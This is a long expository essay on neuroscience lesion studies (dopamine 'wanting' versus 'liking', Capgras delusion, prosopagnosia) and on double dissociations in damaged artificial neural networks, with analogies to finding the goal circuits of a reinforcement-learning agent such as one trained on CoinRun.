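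They did look for activity elsewhere in the brain after DAMGO injections, using a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. Activity appeared to increase in two other hotspots, but neither increase remained statistically significant after correction for the number of regions tested. The only increase that remained significant was in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens. The injections may therefore have increased "wanting" as well.

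The main results fit together as follows.

| Manipulation | "Wanting" | "Liking" |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying dopamine neurons in rats | Lost: they eat nothing voluntarily | Spared |
| Raising dopamine in mutant mice | Raised | Unchanged, or lower for very sweet solutions |
| Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus | Raised | Unchanged or lower |
| Morphine in the nucleus accumbens | Raised | Raised |
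| Damage to the ventral pallidum, another forebrain region | Lost | Lost: even sweet food causes disgust |
| DAMGO in the inner olfactory tubercle | Not measured | Raised |

Destroying dopamine neurons produces a single dissociation: it removes "wanting" and spares "liking". Raising dopamine is consistent with this, since it increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". A double dissociation would also need an injury that removed "liking" and spared "wanting", and nothing in the table does that. Damage to the ventral pallidum removes both, and morphine raises both.

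A single scale of reward nevertheless fits these results poorly. Morphine makes rats eat more and show more pleasure. The eight rats with the least dopamine in the neostriatum ate nothing, but gave an average of 5.9 positive reactions to sugar, compared with 3.3 among the controls. Together these results have the form of a reversed association, because eating and pleasure rise together in one case and move in opposite directions in the other. This evidence is fragile, because the extra pleasure disappeared in the three most depleted rats and the morphine results come from separate experiments. The mutant mice provide some support, since they were keener than normal mice to reach a sweet reward but showed less pleasure at the sweetest solution.

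The two systems also share much of their anatomy. Murata and Berridge note that the hotspots lie inside larger circuits that generate "wanting", and take this as a sign that the two systems are closely connected. Removing a whole region could easily damage both. Dopamine and opioids can have different effects in the same region because they act on different receptors, so some of the separation is chemical and would not appear on an anatomical map. An artificial network has no such chemistry, so if it mixed two functions in the same units, an experimenter would have to look for separate patterns of activity across those units.

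### Effort and addiction

Some researchers doubt that dopamine affects how attractive rewards are at all. *Putting desire on a budget* relates dopamine to how much energy an animal will spend, and cites experiments by John Salamone and colleagues. Changes in dopamine didn't alter which of two foods animals preferred when both were freely available. When the better food required work, more dopamine made the animals work harder for it. On this account, an animal without dopamine might value food as much as before but not consider it worth the effort.

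This view does not easily explain why the rats ignored food under their noses, since eating it would have taken very little effort. Berridge and Robinson also describe experiments in which drugs that block dopamine did not reduce how much sugar solution rat pups swallowed when it flowed into their mouths through a tube. The drugged pups did drink less when they lay in the solution and had to lower their heads to lap it up. Berridge and Robinson suggest that every new lap requires a little "wanting". A supporter of the effort account could reply that every lap also requires a little work, so the experiments don't show which account is right.

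The effort experiments make it harder to treat dopamine as a goal circuit. Damage to a goal circuit should make the animal pursue something else, but dopamine loss reduces the pursuit of food, water and most other rewards together. This suggests that dopamine affects how strongly an animal pursues its goals more than which goals it has.

The "wanting" theory has been most influential in the study of addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people lastingly more responsive to drugs and to reminders of them. These people come to "want" a drug more and more, even if they like it the same or less. Robinson and Berridge intend the theory to explain compulsive use only in a minority of people. They cite estimates that 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become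 addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to develop problematic use.

Pleasure is a poor explanation for the results of two similar experiments with drug users. In one, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often. In the other, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they said had no effect, but they would not work for a placebo.

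The older explanation is that addicted people take drugs to escape withdrawal. This is especially plausible for opioids, which cause severe withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for this reason, but argue that it can't be the main cause of addiction, because people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They also cite evidence that opioid withdrawal makes reminders of the drug more attractive. Both theories therefore predict that people in withdrawal will seek the drug more, so the two are hard to tell apart during withdrawal. Opioid addiction is also a poor case for studying "wanting" without "liking", because opioids act on the same receptors that increase "liking" in the hotspots.

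### Knowing where the food is

Even if "wanting" and "liking" are separate, both are ways of evaluating an outcome. A rat that enjoys sugar but won't walk over to it has lost part of its motivation, but its sense of direction may be intact. The same caution applies to comparisons with artificial agents in which an actor selects actions and a critic estimates reward. "Wanting" also isn't quite the same as having a goal. Berridge distinguishes it from a considered desire for an outcome, and the two can conflict, as when someone feels a powerful urge for a drug while trying to give it up.

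*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third component of reward, separable from "liking" and "wanting". Knowing where food is and how to get there is a kind of competence, so an injury that stopped an animal from seeking food but left this knowledge intact would be much closer to a lesion of the goal circuit.

Genetically altered mice made it possible to look for this pattern. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice whose dopamine neurons cannot make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, they became very inactive and stopped eating. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than normal mice.

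In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tested these mice in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between two arms. Mice given L-dopa found the food about as well as normal mice. In a second experiment, they compared L-dopa with salt water and with caffeine, which makes the mice active without restoring their dopamine. According to the review *Dopamine in the Brain*, mice given caffeine just before training learned where the food was, although their brains contained no dopamine at the time. The mice showed this on a later day, when L-dopa restored their dopamine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

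This design distinguishes a mouse that has not learned from one that lacks motivation, because L-dopa temporarily reversed the deficit and the mouse's behaviour then showed what it had already learned.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine does matter for learning. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that dopamine-deficient mice learned which of two levers produced food when given L-dopa, but not when given caffeine. On caffeine they were also slower to collect the food they had earned, so a lack of interest may explain some of their failure. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* reports that mice with impaired dopamine release took longer than normal mice to learn which arm of a T-maze held food. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review, cites work on mice whose dopamine neurons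 could not fire normal bursts. These mice had trouble learning mazes and other tasks, and their performance on tasks they already knew did not explain this trouble.

Researchers also disagree about why dopamine-deficient mice starve. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* attributes it to a failure to learn to look for food, which would be a failure of competence. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly they start eating after L-dopa, unless they learn extremely fast. But Robinson and colleagues' result shows only that mice can learn one fairly simple fact without dopamine. Dopamine may still normally help them learn, or they may need it for harder tasks. Berridge and Robinson make the same reservation about their depleted rats, whose brains may normally use dopamine for functions that can continue without it.

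### Rats that seek but cannot find

The opposite injury would spare the animal's motivation but remove its knowledge of how to reach the goal. In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues came close to this with rats that had lost the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering places. They put each rat in a circular pool of cloudy water with a small platform just below the surface. Rats dislike swimming, and they could get out only by finding the platform. Because they couldn't see it, they had to remember where it was relative to the surrounding room.

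Normal rats and rats with damage only to the cortex overlying the hippocampus soon learned to swim almost straight to the hidden platform from any starting point. Rats without a hippocampus kept taking long, roundabout routes. When the experimenters made the platform visible above the water, these rats swam to it about as well as the others, so they clearly still wanted to get out and could swim where they wanted to go. Their difficulty returned when the platform was hidden again. When there was no platform in the pool, normal rats searched around its old position, but rats without a hippocampus did not favor that area.

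Together with the T-maze experiment, this comes close to a double dissociation between seeking a goal and knowing where it is. The mice without dopamine knew where the food was but did not go after it, while the rats without a hippocampus went after the platform without knowing where it was. But the experiments used different species, goals and mazes. A proper test would use the same task for both injuries and score both kinds of animal on both functions. The hippocampus may also depend on dopamine to some extent. The review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes an experiment in which rats could solve a maze either by remembering a place or by repeating a turn. Depleting the hippocampus of dopamine and related chemicals made them rely mostly on the turn.

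The rats also lost a fairly narrow competence. They could still swim, steer and recognize a platform, and would presumably have escaped from any pool where they could see the platform. A network with similar damage might fail only when it had to reach a remembered location, so an experimenter who tested it on only one kind of level could miss the damage or overestimate it.

### Does the action depend on the outcome?

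None of these experiments shows whether an animal acts because of what its action will bring. A rat that turns left in a maze might expect food there and want it, or it might have acquired a habit of turning left. Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two. In this procedure, a hungry rat learns that one action earns sugar solution and another earns food pellets. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it drinks sugar solution somewhere else. In the test, the rat can perform either action again, but neither earns anything. The rat therefore can't discover during the test that the sugar has become unpleasant. If it cuts back on the action that used to earn sugar but not on the other, its behaviour depends on the current value of the outcome.

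Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often fail this test at first. Berridge and Robinson describe how the animals keep working for a food that would now disgust them, as if it were still as good as when they last tasted it. If they can taste the food again beforehand, they do less of the action that produces it and continue the other action as before. So a rat may know which action produces which food and still act on an outdated value. Very long training can also turn an action into a habit that no longer depends on the reward.

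The same test would help show whether the agent is only a bundle of reflexes. An agent that runs right because it values the right-hand end should stop if that end loses its value, whereas one with a reflex for running right should carry on. The experimenter would need a way to change the value without retraining the agent. Hunger and illness do this in a rat, but a network like the one that plays CoinRun has no equivalent. The experimenter could instead train an agent with an extra input that indicates which object is currently worth points, then change that input and watch the agent's first turn on a new level, before it receives any reward.

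## Patients: Capgras delusion and loss of face recognition

Unlike rats, people can say what they recognize, so two disorders of face recognition have let neuropsychologists compare what patients say about a face with how their bodies react to it. People with prosopagnosia can no longer recognize familiar faces, usually because of damage to the lower part of the temporal lobes, although they still know the same people by their voices. People with Capgras delusion can see that someone looks just like their father or their wife, but insist the person is an impostor.

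Capgras delusion most often accompanies a psychiatric illness such as paranoid schizophrenia, but it can also follow a brain injury. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a teacher who, after a car crash, came to believe that his wife had died in it and that an impostor was living with him. The belief is puzzling because these patients must recognize the face in some sense to say whom the impostor resembles.

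### Reactions without recognition

Researchers measure the body's reaction to a face by skin conductance. They attach two electrodes to a person's fingers, apply a small voltage and record how easily current passes. Arousal raises the level of sweat in the skin's ducts, even when the person isn't visibly sweating, and sweat conducts electricity well. Conductance peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears, and the peak is normally much larger for a familiar face. Conductance rises with arousal of any kind, so it can't distinguish affection from fear or surprise.

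In 1984 the neuropsychologist Bauer tested a prosopagnosic patient called LF with an adapted version of the guilty knowledge test, a lie-detection technique that looks for bodily reactions to facts a suspect denies knowing. LF could not identify familiar faces, but LF's skin conductance showed that some part of the brain still responded to who they were. Psychologists call this covert recognition, as opposed to overt recognition, which a patient can report. *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), by Tranel and Damasio, describes four more such patients, who all reacted more often and more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. However, only some people with prosopagnosia show covert recognition.

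Bauer proposed that the brain has two routes for recognizing faces. A lower route from the visual cortex identifies the face, and an upper route detects whether the face matters. On this account, only the lower route was damaged in LF.

### The mirror image

Ellis and Young (1990), in *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications*, suggested that Capgras delusion might come from damage opposite to that which causes loss of face recognition. A man with this damage would recognize his wife's face but lack the emotional response that normally confirms who she is. He might then resolve the conflict by deciding that she was an impostor. Ellis and Young predicted that people with Capgras delusion would identify familiar faces without the usual increase in skin conductance.

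Ellis and colleagues tested the prediction in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), comparing five psychiatric patients with the delusion to five other psychiatric patients and five members of the public. Both comparison groups had stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients' responses to faces were weak overall. Generally weak skin responses don't seem to explain this, because the patients responded to a repeated loud tone about as much as the members of the public did, and their responses faded in the same way as the tone became familiar.

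*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes a 30-year-old man, DS, who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. DS said that the man who brought him to the laboratory "looks exactly like my father but he really isn't", and guessed that his father might have hired this man to look after him. He had a weaker delusion of the same kind about his mother. According to his parents, he never took either of them for an impostor on the telephone.

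The researchers showed DS photographs of his family and of celebrities, mixed with photographs of strangers, in three sessions over six weeks. Each photograph stayed on the screen for two seconds. His average responses, in microsiemens, were as follows.

| Session | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 (7 photographs) | 0.03 (8 photographs) |
| 2 | 0.64 (3 photographs) | 0.55 (13 photographs) |
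| 3 | 0.46 (7 photographs) | 0.72 (16 photographs) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Six students took the same kind of test, and all of them reacted more strongly on average to familiar faces, by a factor of between 2 and 10. The difference was significant in five of them. But DS differed from the students less than this suggests, because in the first session his average response to familiar faces was four times his response to strangers, which is within the students' range. With so few photographs, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance. Hirstein and Ramachandran call the result highly tentative. The five patients in Ellis's study are better evidence.

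Other tests made it unlikely that DS had lost face recognition or emotion altogether. He recognized Bill Clinton and Albert Einstein. When he had to say whether two photographs showed the same stranger, he was right in 14 of 16 trials, while four other people got all 16 right. He could tell which emotions people were expressing, he laughed and grew impatient during the sessions, and his skin reacted normally to deep breathing and sudden loud noises.

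Hirstein and Ramachandran concluded that face-processing areas in the temporal lobe had lost their connection to the limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in emotion. They preferred this explanation to damage in Bauer's upper route because that route mainly carries information from the edges of vision, whereas people usually look straight at a face. The upper route also lacks the lower route's dense connections to the amygdala, a limbic structure that plays a large part in emotional reactions. Their third reason was that Capgras patients with damage towards the back of the brain tend to have it in the temporal lobe.

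No scan confirmed the proposed disconnection. A CT scan found damage on both sides of the brain, mostly in the frontal lobes, but could not have shown such a subtle break. DS also had problems that a missing emotional response doesn't obviously explain. He was very poor at judging where a person in a photograph was looking. At the smallest angle tested, he was right 17% of the time, compared with 70% for other people. During this test, he decided that photographs of one woman showed three different women. Hirstein and Ramachandran suspect a wider fault in memory, in which the brain sometimes starts a new "file" for a person it has already met.

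### Recognition without reactions

In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) later reported the opposite of covert recognition in four patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients identified familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces.

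The frontal and prosopagnosic patients together show a double dissociation that a single pool of knowledge about faces can't easily explain. If the frontal patients had enough of that knowledge left to name people normally, they should have reacted to them at least as well as patients who couldn't name anyone.

However, this double dissociation doesn't show whether the brain has one system for recognizing faces or two. Bauer's theory has two separate systems. In a later model by Breen and colleagues, which Ellis and Lewis adapt, a single system recognizes the face and then sends signals along two branches. One leads to the person's name and the facts the viewer knows about them, and the other leads to an emotional response. An injury to the first branch would cause prosopagnosia with covert recognition, while an injury to the second would leave recognition intact but remove the emotional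 response. Both theories predict the same double dissociation, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as which parts of the brain can recognize faces.

### Why the frontal patients had no delusion

None of the four frontal patients believed that an impostor had replaced anyone. They apparently lacked the same response that people with Capgras delusion lack, so its absence can't be enough to cause the delusion.

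Two-factor theories attribute the delusion to two faults. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* describes the first as a deficit that supplies the strange evidence, such as a wife's face that arouses no feeling. The second is a faulty or biased way of evaluating beliefs, which explains why the patient accepts such an implausible conclusion. Hirstein and Ramachandran had wondered why DS didn't simply conclude that the man was his father and that he no longer felt any warmth toward him. They suggested that a lesion in the right hemisphere had damaged a mechanism that checks beliefs for consistency.

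DS's father once walked into his son's room and announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China. DS seemed to accept this, but a week later he said the impostor had returned. His father thought DS had accepted him intellectually but not emotionally. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that a missing feeling kept prompting the belief even after his father had talked him out of it.

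The main alternative is the psychologist Brendan Maher's one-factor theory, which Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, contrasts with the two-factor view. For Maher, the strange experience is the only abnormality, and the delusion is a normal attempt to explain it. The frontal patients, who did not form the delusion, are counterexamples only if they had the strange experience, and Ellis and Lewis point out that they may not have. Their emotional response to a familiar face may have been intact, and the injury may have interrupted only a later step, between that response and the sweat glands.

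The double dissociation is also weaker if the frontal patients still felt the usual emotional response, because their injury then separated recognition from sweating but not from emotion. The evidence that recognition can survive without the emotional response would then have to come from the Capgras patients, whose injuries are less well defined and whose delusion suggests that something did feel wrong.

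Corlett has since used details of these four patients' skin responses and brain damage to criticize the two-factor theory. *Measles, magic and misidentifications* defends the theory, arguing that others had already answered one of Corlett's two main challenges and that the other is overstated. *What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) extends the theory to people who believe that an acquaintance, a familiar voice, a pet or a possession is a substitute. It argues that in all these cases a weak bodily response to something familiar prompts the idea of a substitute, and that the idea becomes a belief only if the person's ability to evaluate hypotheses is also impaired.

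### Covert recognition with no separate route

The other half of the double dissociation, covert recognition in prosopagnosia, has a simpler explanation than a spared emotional route. In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (1993), Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera proposed that the patients' face-recognition system is damaged but not destroyed, and that tests of covert recognition are good at detecting what remains. They built a small neural network to recognize faces, then damaged the parts that processed visual information. Although the network had no separate route for covert recognition, it still showed covert recognition after the damage in three quite different kinds of task.

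A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network produces a name once the activity of a certain unit reaches 1.0. In the intact network, the right face raises that activity to 1.2. After damage, the face raises it only to 0.4, so the network can't name anyone from their face. The printed name adds 0.1 at each step, so the unit needs ten steps to reach 1.0 from the printed name alone, but only six if the right face comes just before it. The face still makes the name easier to recognize, although it can no longer produce the name by itself.

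Some people with prosopagnosia show the same pattern. They decide more quickly that a printed name belongs to a celebrity if they have just seen that celebrity's face, even though they didn't recognize it. They also learn to match a face with its correct name more easily than with a wrong one. Farah and colleagues argue that neither result requires an undamaged recognition system that has lost its link to consciousness.

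Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, objected that the Farah network reproduced only the results it was built to reproduce. They compared it with their own earlier model, which uses single units to represent particular faces and people, whereas the Farah network represents a person as a pattern of activity across many units. Their model could usually account for findings it was not built to explain. They argued that a model designed to fit one set of data rarely reveals much about the mind.

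That is a fair criticism of the Farah network as a theory of face recognition, but it isn't evidence for a separate route. The rival model in Burton, Young and colleagues' *Understanding covert recognition* also has a single route. Changing one set of its connections was enough to reproduce the results of a prosopagnosic patient, PH, on two indirect tests. Both sides therefore agree that damage to one route can produce covert recognition of this kind.

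*Simulation and explanation*, by Burton and Young, lists how to explain provoked overt recognition among the remaining disagreements. A patient called PV could not name any of eight faces shown together. When the researchers told her that all eight had the same profession, she realized that they were politicians, named seven and gave details about the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognized in 15 years. Later, when she saw them one at a time, she again recognized none.

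Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2023), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, found something similar in a man they call Herschel, who had lost his ability to recognize faces after two strokes. In the first session, they showed him six photographs of each of ten famous people, one at a time. For six of the ten people, he recognized none of the photographs. When he saw each person's photographs together, he recognized three of those six people, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. The extra time or a hint may have helped, because single photographs appeared for three seconds, while the groups stayed on the screen until he answered, and the researchers told him that all the photographs in a group showed the same person. He never claimed to recognize a stranger, so he wasn't simply guessing more freely.

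Pitcher and colleagues regard such cases as a severe challenge to the idea that an intact recognition system has been cut off from awareness. A hint shouldn't restore a broken link, but it could raise a weak signal above a threshold. In the made-up example, a hint worth 0.6 would be enough.

Damage to a single route still doesn't explain people who name faces normally but show no skin response. Nor does it explain BP, a psychiatric patient with Capgras delusion whom Ellis, Lewis and colleagues tested in *Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces* (2000). BP's skin conductance did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but seeing faces had the normal effect on how quickly she responded to names. Ellis and Lewis infer at least two kinds of covert recognition. The effects on reaction times probably depend on the same route as conscious recognition, as in the simulations,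 while the skin response depends on a separate emotional branch.

### Cut connections and lost components

The telephone calls and DS's normal reactions to noise suggest that his emotional machinery still worked but no longer received the right signal from his parents' faces. If Hirstein and Ramachandran had tested him only with photographs of his parents, they might have concluded that he had lost his emotional attachment to them, because a cut connection can produce the same test result as a lost component.

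*Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, 2001) describes a patient with the reverse problem, a form of Capgras delusion specific to voices. Sight and hearing may therefore have separate links to the emotional response, so that an injury could cut one without affecting the other. The comparison with DS is incomplete because nobody measured his skin response to his parents' voices.

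Researchers who ablate part of a network could make the same mistake. If that part only passes a signal along, everything that depends on the signal will fail, and they may credit the part with a function that another part performs. The rest of the system may also behave differently without the signal. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized the "locality" assumption that undamaged parts go on working as before. In *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997), Farah explained that the claim was only that modularity does not always hold. If Maher is right, the Capgras delusion is itself an example of an undamaged part behaving differently, since healthy reasoning produces a bizarre belief when an expected feeling is missing.

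Similarly, an artificial agent might identify an object correctly without that information reaching whatever part of the network assigns value to the object. If a lesion cut this link in an agent trained to collect coins, the agent would run past coins but still pass the earlier landmark test for seeing them, so an experimenter would probably conclude that it had lost its goal.

As an equivalent of the telephone call, an experimenter could signal the coin through another input, such as a tone that had always accompanied coins during training. If the agent then went for the coin, the goal would have survived and only the visual link would be broken. The experimenter could also record the coin detector's normal activity and insert it beyond the cut, which no one could do for DS.

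The analogy is loose, partly because DS seems to have still cared about his real father, whom he believed to be somewhere else. An agent without such beliefs would stop pursuing coins. An artificial agent also has no skin conductance to measure. The closest equivalent in the CoinRun agent is probably the part that estimates future reward, and an experimenter could check whether its estimate rises when a coin comes into view. But that estimate did not match the agent's behaviour at the end wall, so a normal estimate would not guarantee normal pursuit.

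## Damage to small networks whose structure is known

Researchers can damage an artificial network or circuit whose structure they already know, then check whether the usual inference from a double dissociation would have recovered that structure. The inference often fails this test. Nobody can do the same for DS, because the theory of a cut connection can't be checked against DS's actual wiring.

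### Networks that read for meaning

Much of this work began with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually also visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Most also find concrete words like "table" easier to read than abstract words like "justice". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, point out that researchers had little understanding of why so many symptoms occur together in nearly every patient.

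In 1991 Hinton and Shallice had reproduced both kinds of error by damaging a single network. It received the letters of a word and produced a pattern of activity across units that stood for features of the word's meaning. Activity then circulated through these units until it settled into an attractor, a pattern that the network reaches from many nearby starting points. In the intact network, the letters of "river" had to produce only roughly the right pattern, because the activity would then settle into the attractor for "river". After damage, the activity could start closer to the attractor for a word with a similar meaning or spelling, and the network would give that word instead.

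Plaut and Shallice extended the network so that it could also pronounce words. Bullinaria describes the version they used to study concreteness, which had a vocabulary of 40 words. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with ten hidden units between letters and meaning and ten more between meaning and sound. Ten "clean-up" units helped the meaning units settle, and another ten helped the sound units.

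Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract ones, following earlier theories that concrete words have richer meanings. A table, for example, has a shape, a material and a usual place in a house, while justice has none of these. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that the extra features let concrete words make better use of the recurrent connections, through which activity circulates, and depend less on the direct path from the letters.

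Lesions in two places in the network produced a double dissociation. Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Two patients show a similar contrast. PW could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, whereas CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The network produced its dissociation without separate modules for concrete and abstract words, which a neuropsychologist might infer from such a contrast in patients. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

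Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, then found that individual lesions of equal size varied in their effects. According to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage at each site had a typical effect, but random damage at either site could also produce the opposite pattern. A single patient who reads concrete words badly could therefore have damage at either site. Plaut took this as a warning about studies of single patients.

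### Double dissociations that fade as networks grow

In a very small network, removing one connection can be enough. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. The copying rule applied to 224 strings, and the other 32 were exceptions. These were some of the strongest effects:

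| Part removed | Errors on strings that follow the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damaging each of the two connections separately produces a cleaner double dissociation than most patients show. But Bullinaria and Chater argue that such parts have no identifiable function. They matter only because the network is so small that many of its answers depend on each of them.

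Bullinaria and Chater also tried random weights, so that the network had learned nothing. In 293 of 10,000 trials, they found a large difference between the two kinds of string, though only about ten differences that large would be expected under a standard significance test. The test assumes that errors occur independently, but one weight in a network can cause many errors at once. On another task, large differences were much rarer than expected under the test.

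In later work with Chater (1995), Bullinaria found that these double dissociations disappear in larger networks. He explains in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that each hidden unit in a larger network contributes only a little to any output. Only a single dissociation remains, in which regular items survive damage better than irregular ones.

This advantage comes from the way networks learn. Training on the word "dint" also improves a network's reading of "tint", because both words require similar changes to the weights. Training on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" worse, and training on "comb" has little effect on it. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, and the network produces them by a wider margin. Damage reduces the margins of all words, so irregular words usually fail first. Bullinaria and Chater found much the same pattern whether they removed units, removed connections,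 shrank all the weights or added random noise.

The networks have to be surprisingly large to keep their outputs from depending heavily on single contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units, Bullinaria found that many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because other contributions partly cancelled them. Removing one of these could reverse the output. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were this large. Bullinaria suggests using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

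A damaged network with a single reading route can lose the ability to read irregular words, as KT did. According to Bullinaria, it does not show the opposite problem, seen in WB, who could read real words but not made-up ones. The double dissociation between these patients is therefore stronger evidence for more than one reading mechanism than the 16-unit network might suggest, although the two mechanisms need not be the parallel routes described earlier.

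### Frequent items and rare ones

After damage, a network can retain irregular items better than regular ones if the irregular items occur often enough in training. In 1993 Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and concluded that regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage, but the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often in training.

Bullinaria varied this ratio in a network with 100 hidden units, trained on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often, the effects of regularity and frequency nearly balanced. The network then lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular items under heavy damage. Removing carefully chosen numbers of hidden units in one case and connections in another could even produce a cross-over, which a simple resource artefact cannot do. A similar balance could occur in real languages,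 where irregular words tend to become regular or die out unless people use them often.

An agent's training may have a similar imbalance. In CoinRun, heading right was useful on every level, while handling a particular obstacle was useful only on levels that contained it. If behaviors that were useful more often in training survive damage better, diffuse damage could make the agent worse at the rarer obstacles while it continued to head right. This would look like a lesion to a competence circuit, even in a network with no such circuit.

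### What counts as a module

Bullinaria sees no conflict with Plaut's result. The letter connections and clean-up connections are not modules in the usual sense, but concrete and abstract words depend on them to different degrees, so it is not surprising that damaging them has opposite effects. On this view, the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from elsewhere in the mind, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition includes none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word.

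*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes an older and simpler picture of a mind's "functional architecture", in which pathways connect discrete components that each have their own function. Plaut's network does not fit this picture, because it has a division of labour but no component that serves only one kind of word. For an engineer who wants to change an agent's goal, whether the network has separate components matters less than how much of the agent's skill depends on the same connections as the goal.

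The dispute is only partly about words, though. Bullinaria's explanation accounts for the average effect of damage at each site, but not for the individual lesions that had the opposite effect. Those opposite effects may be accidents of the kind Bullinaria attributes to small networks, since this network had only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer.

### Opposite ends of a bell curve

Chance can produce opposite dissociations even when the amount of damage is constant. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network with 130 input, 200 hidden and 160 output units to form noun plurals and verb past tenses. They then made 1,065 separate lesions to one trained network, each time removing a random 3% of its connections.

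The scores on each kind of word roughly formed a bell curve, with most lesions doing moderate harm. A few lesions left irregular nouns largely intact and badly impaired regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Someone who saw only one lesion from each of these two groups would report a double dissociation, although the network had a single route and all the lesions were equally severe. Juola and Plunkett compare this to neurologists publishing the cases of their most interesting patients and not those of the many with ordinary head injuries.

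Such pairs can arise easily. Suppose that lesions affect abilities A and B independently, and that the scores on each follow a bell curve. About 16% of lesions will leave A at least one standard deviation below its average, and about 16% will leave B at least one standard deviation above its average. About 2.5% will do both, so a researcher can expect about 25 such lesions among 1,000 random ones, and another 25 with the opposite pattern. In Juola and Plunkett's network the scores were correlated, which makes opposite cases rarer, but such cases were still easy to find.

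Their test probably exaggerates the problem. The undamaged network knew only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns, so losing one noun lowered its score by 5% of its normal level. They also tested the network at a stage of training when it performed relatively badly, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. An experiment on an agent could reduce this noise by testing each lesion on thousands of new levels.

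### A hundred simulated patients

Malharin and colleagues asked whether Plaut's double dissociation would appear in a simpler network. Their network had only two sets of units, 51 for letters and 113 for features of meaning, with direct connections between them. Each meaning unit also had a recurrent connection to every other meaning unit. The network had no hidden layer, which left less room for separate functions to develop. It learned 80 short words, 60 concrete and 20 abstract.

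The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They used the weights reached after 25 passes through the vocabulary, by which time an early advantage for concrete words had disappeared. Ten copies of each network gave them 100 simulated patients. They then removed connections at random, either between letters and meaning or among the meaning units, in steps from 10% to 80%. They measured error as the distance between the pattern of meaning the network produced and the correct one.

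Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually affected abstract words more than concrete ones. But at every level of damage, some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage at this one site could therefore produce both halves of a double dissociation. It made little difference which of the ten trained networks a patient came from.

Damage to the recurrent connections affected concrete words more in all patients except a few borderline cases with slight damage. These connections therefore seem to have a particular role in processing concrete words. Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the connections keep concrete meanings apart, because those meanings share more features. This role is clear from the results of all 100 patients, but two selected patients would not reveal it, since a patient with trouble reading concrete words could have damage at either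 site.

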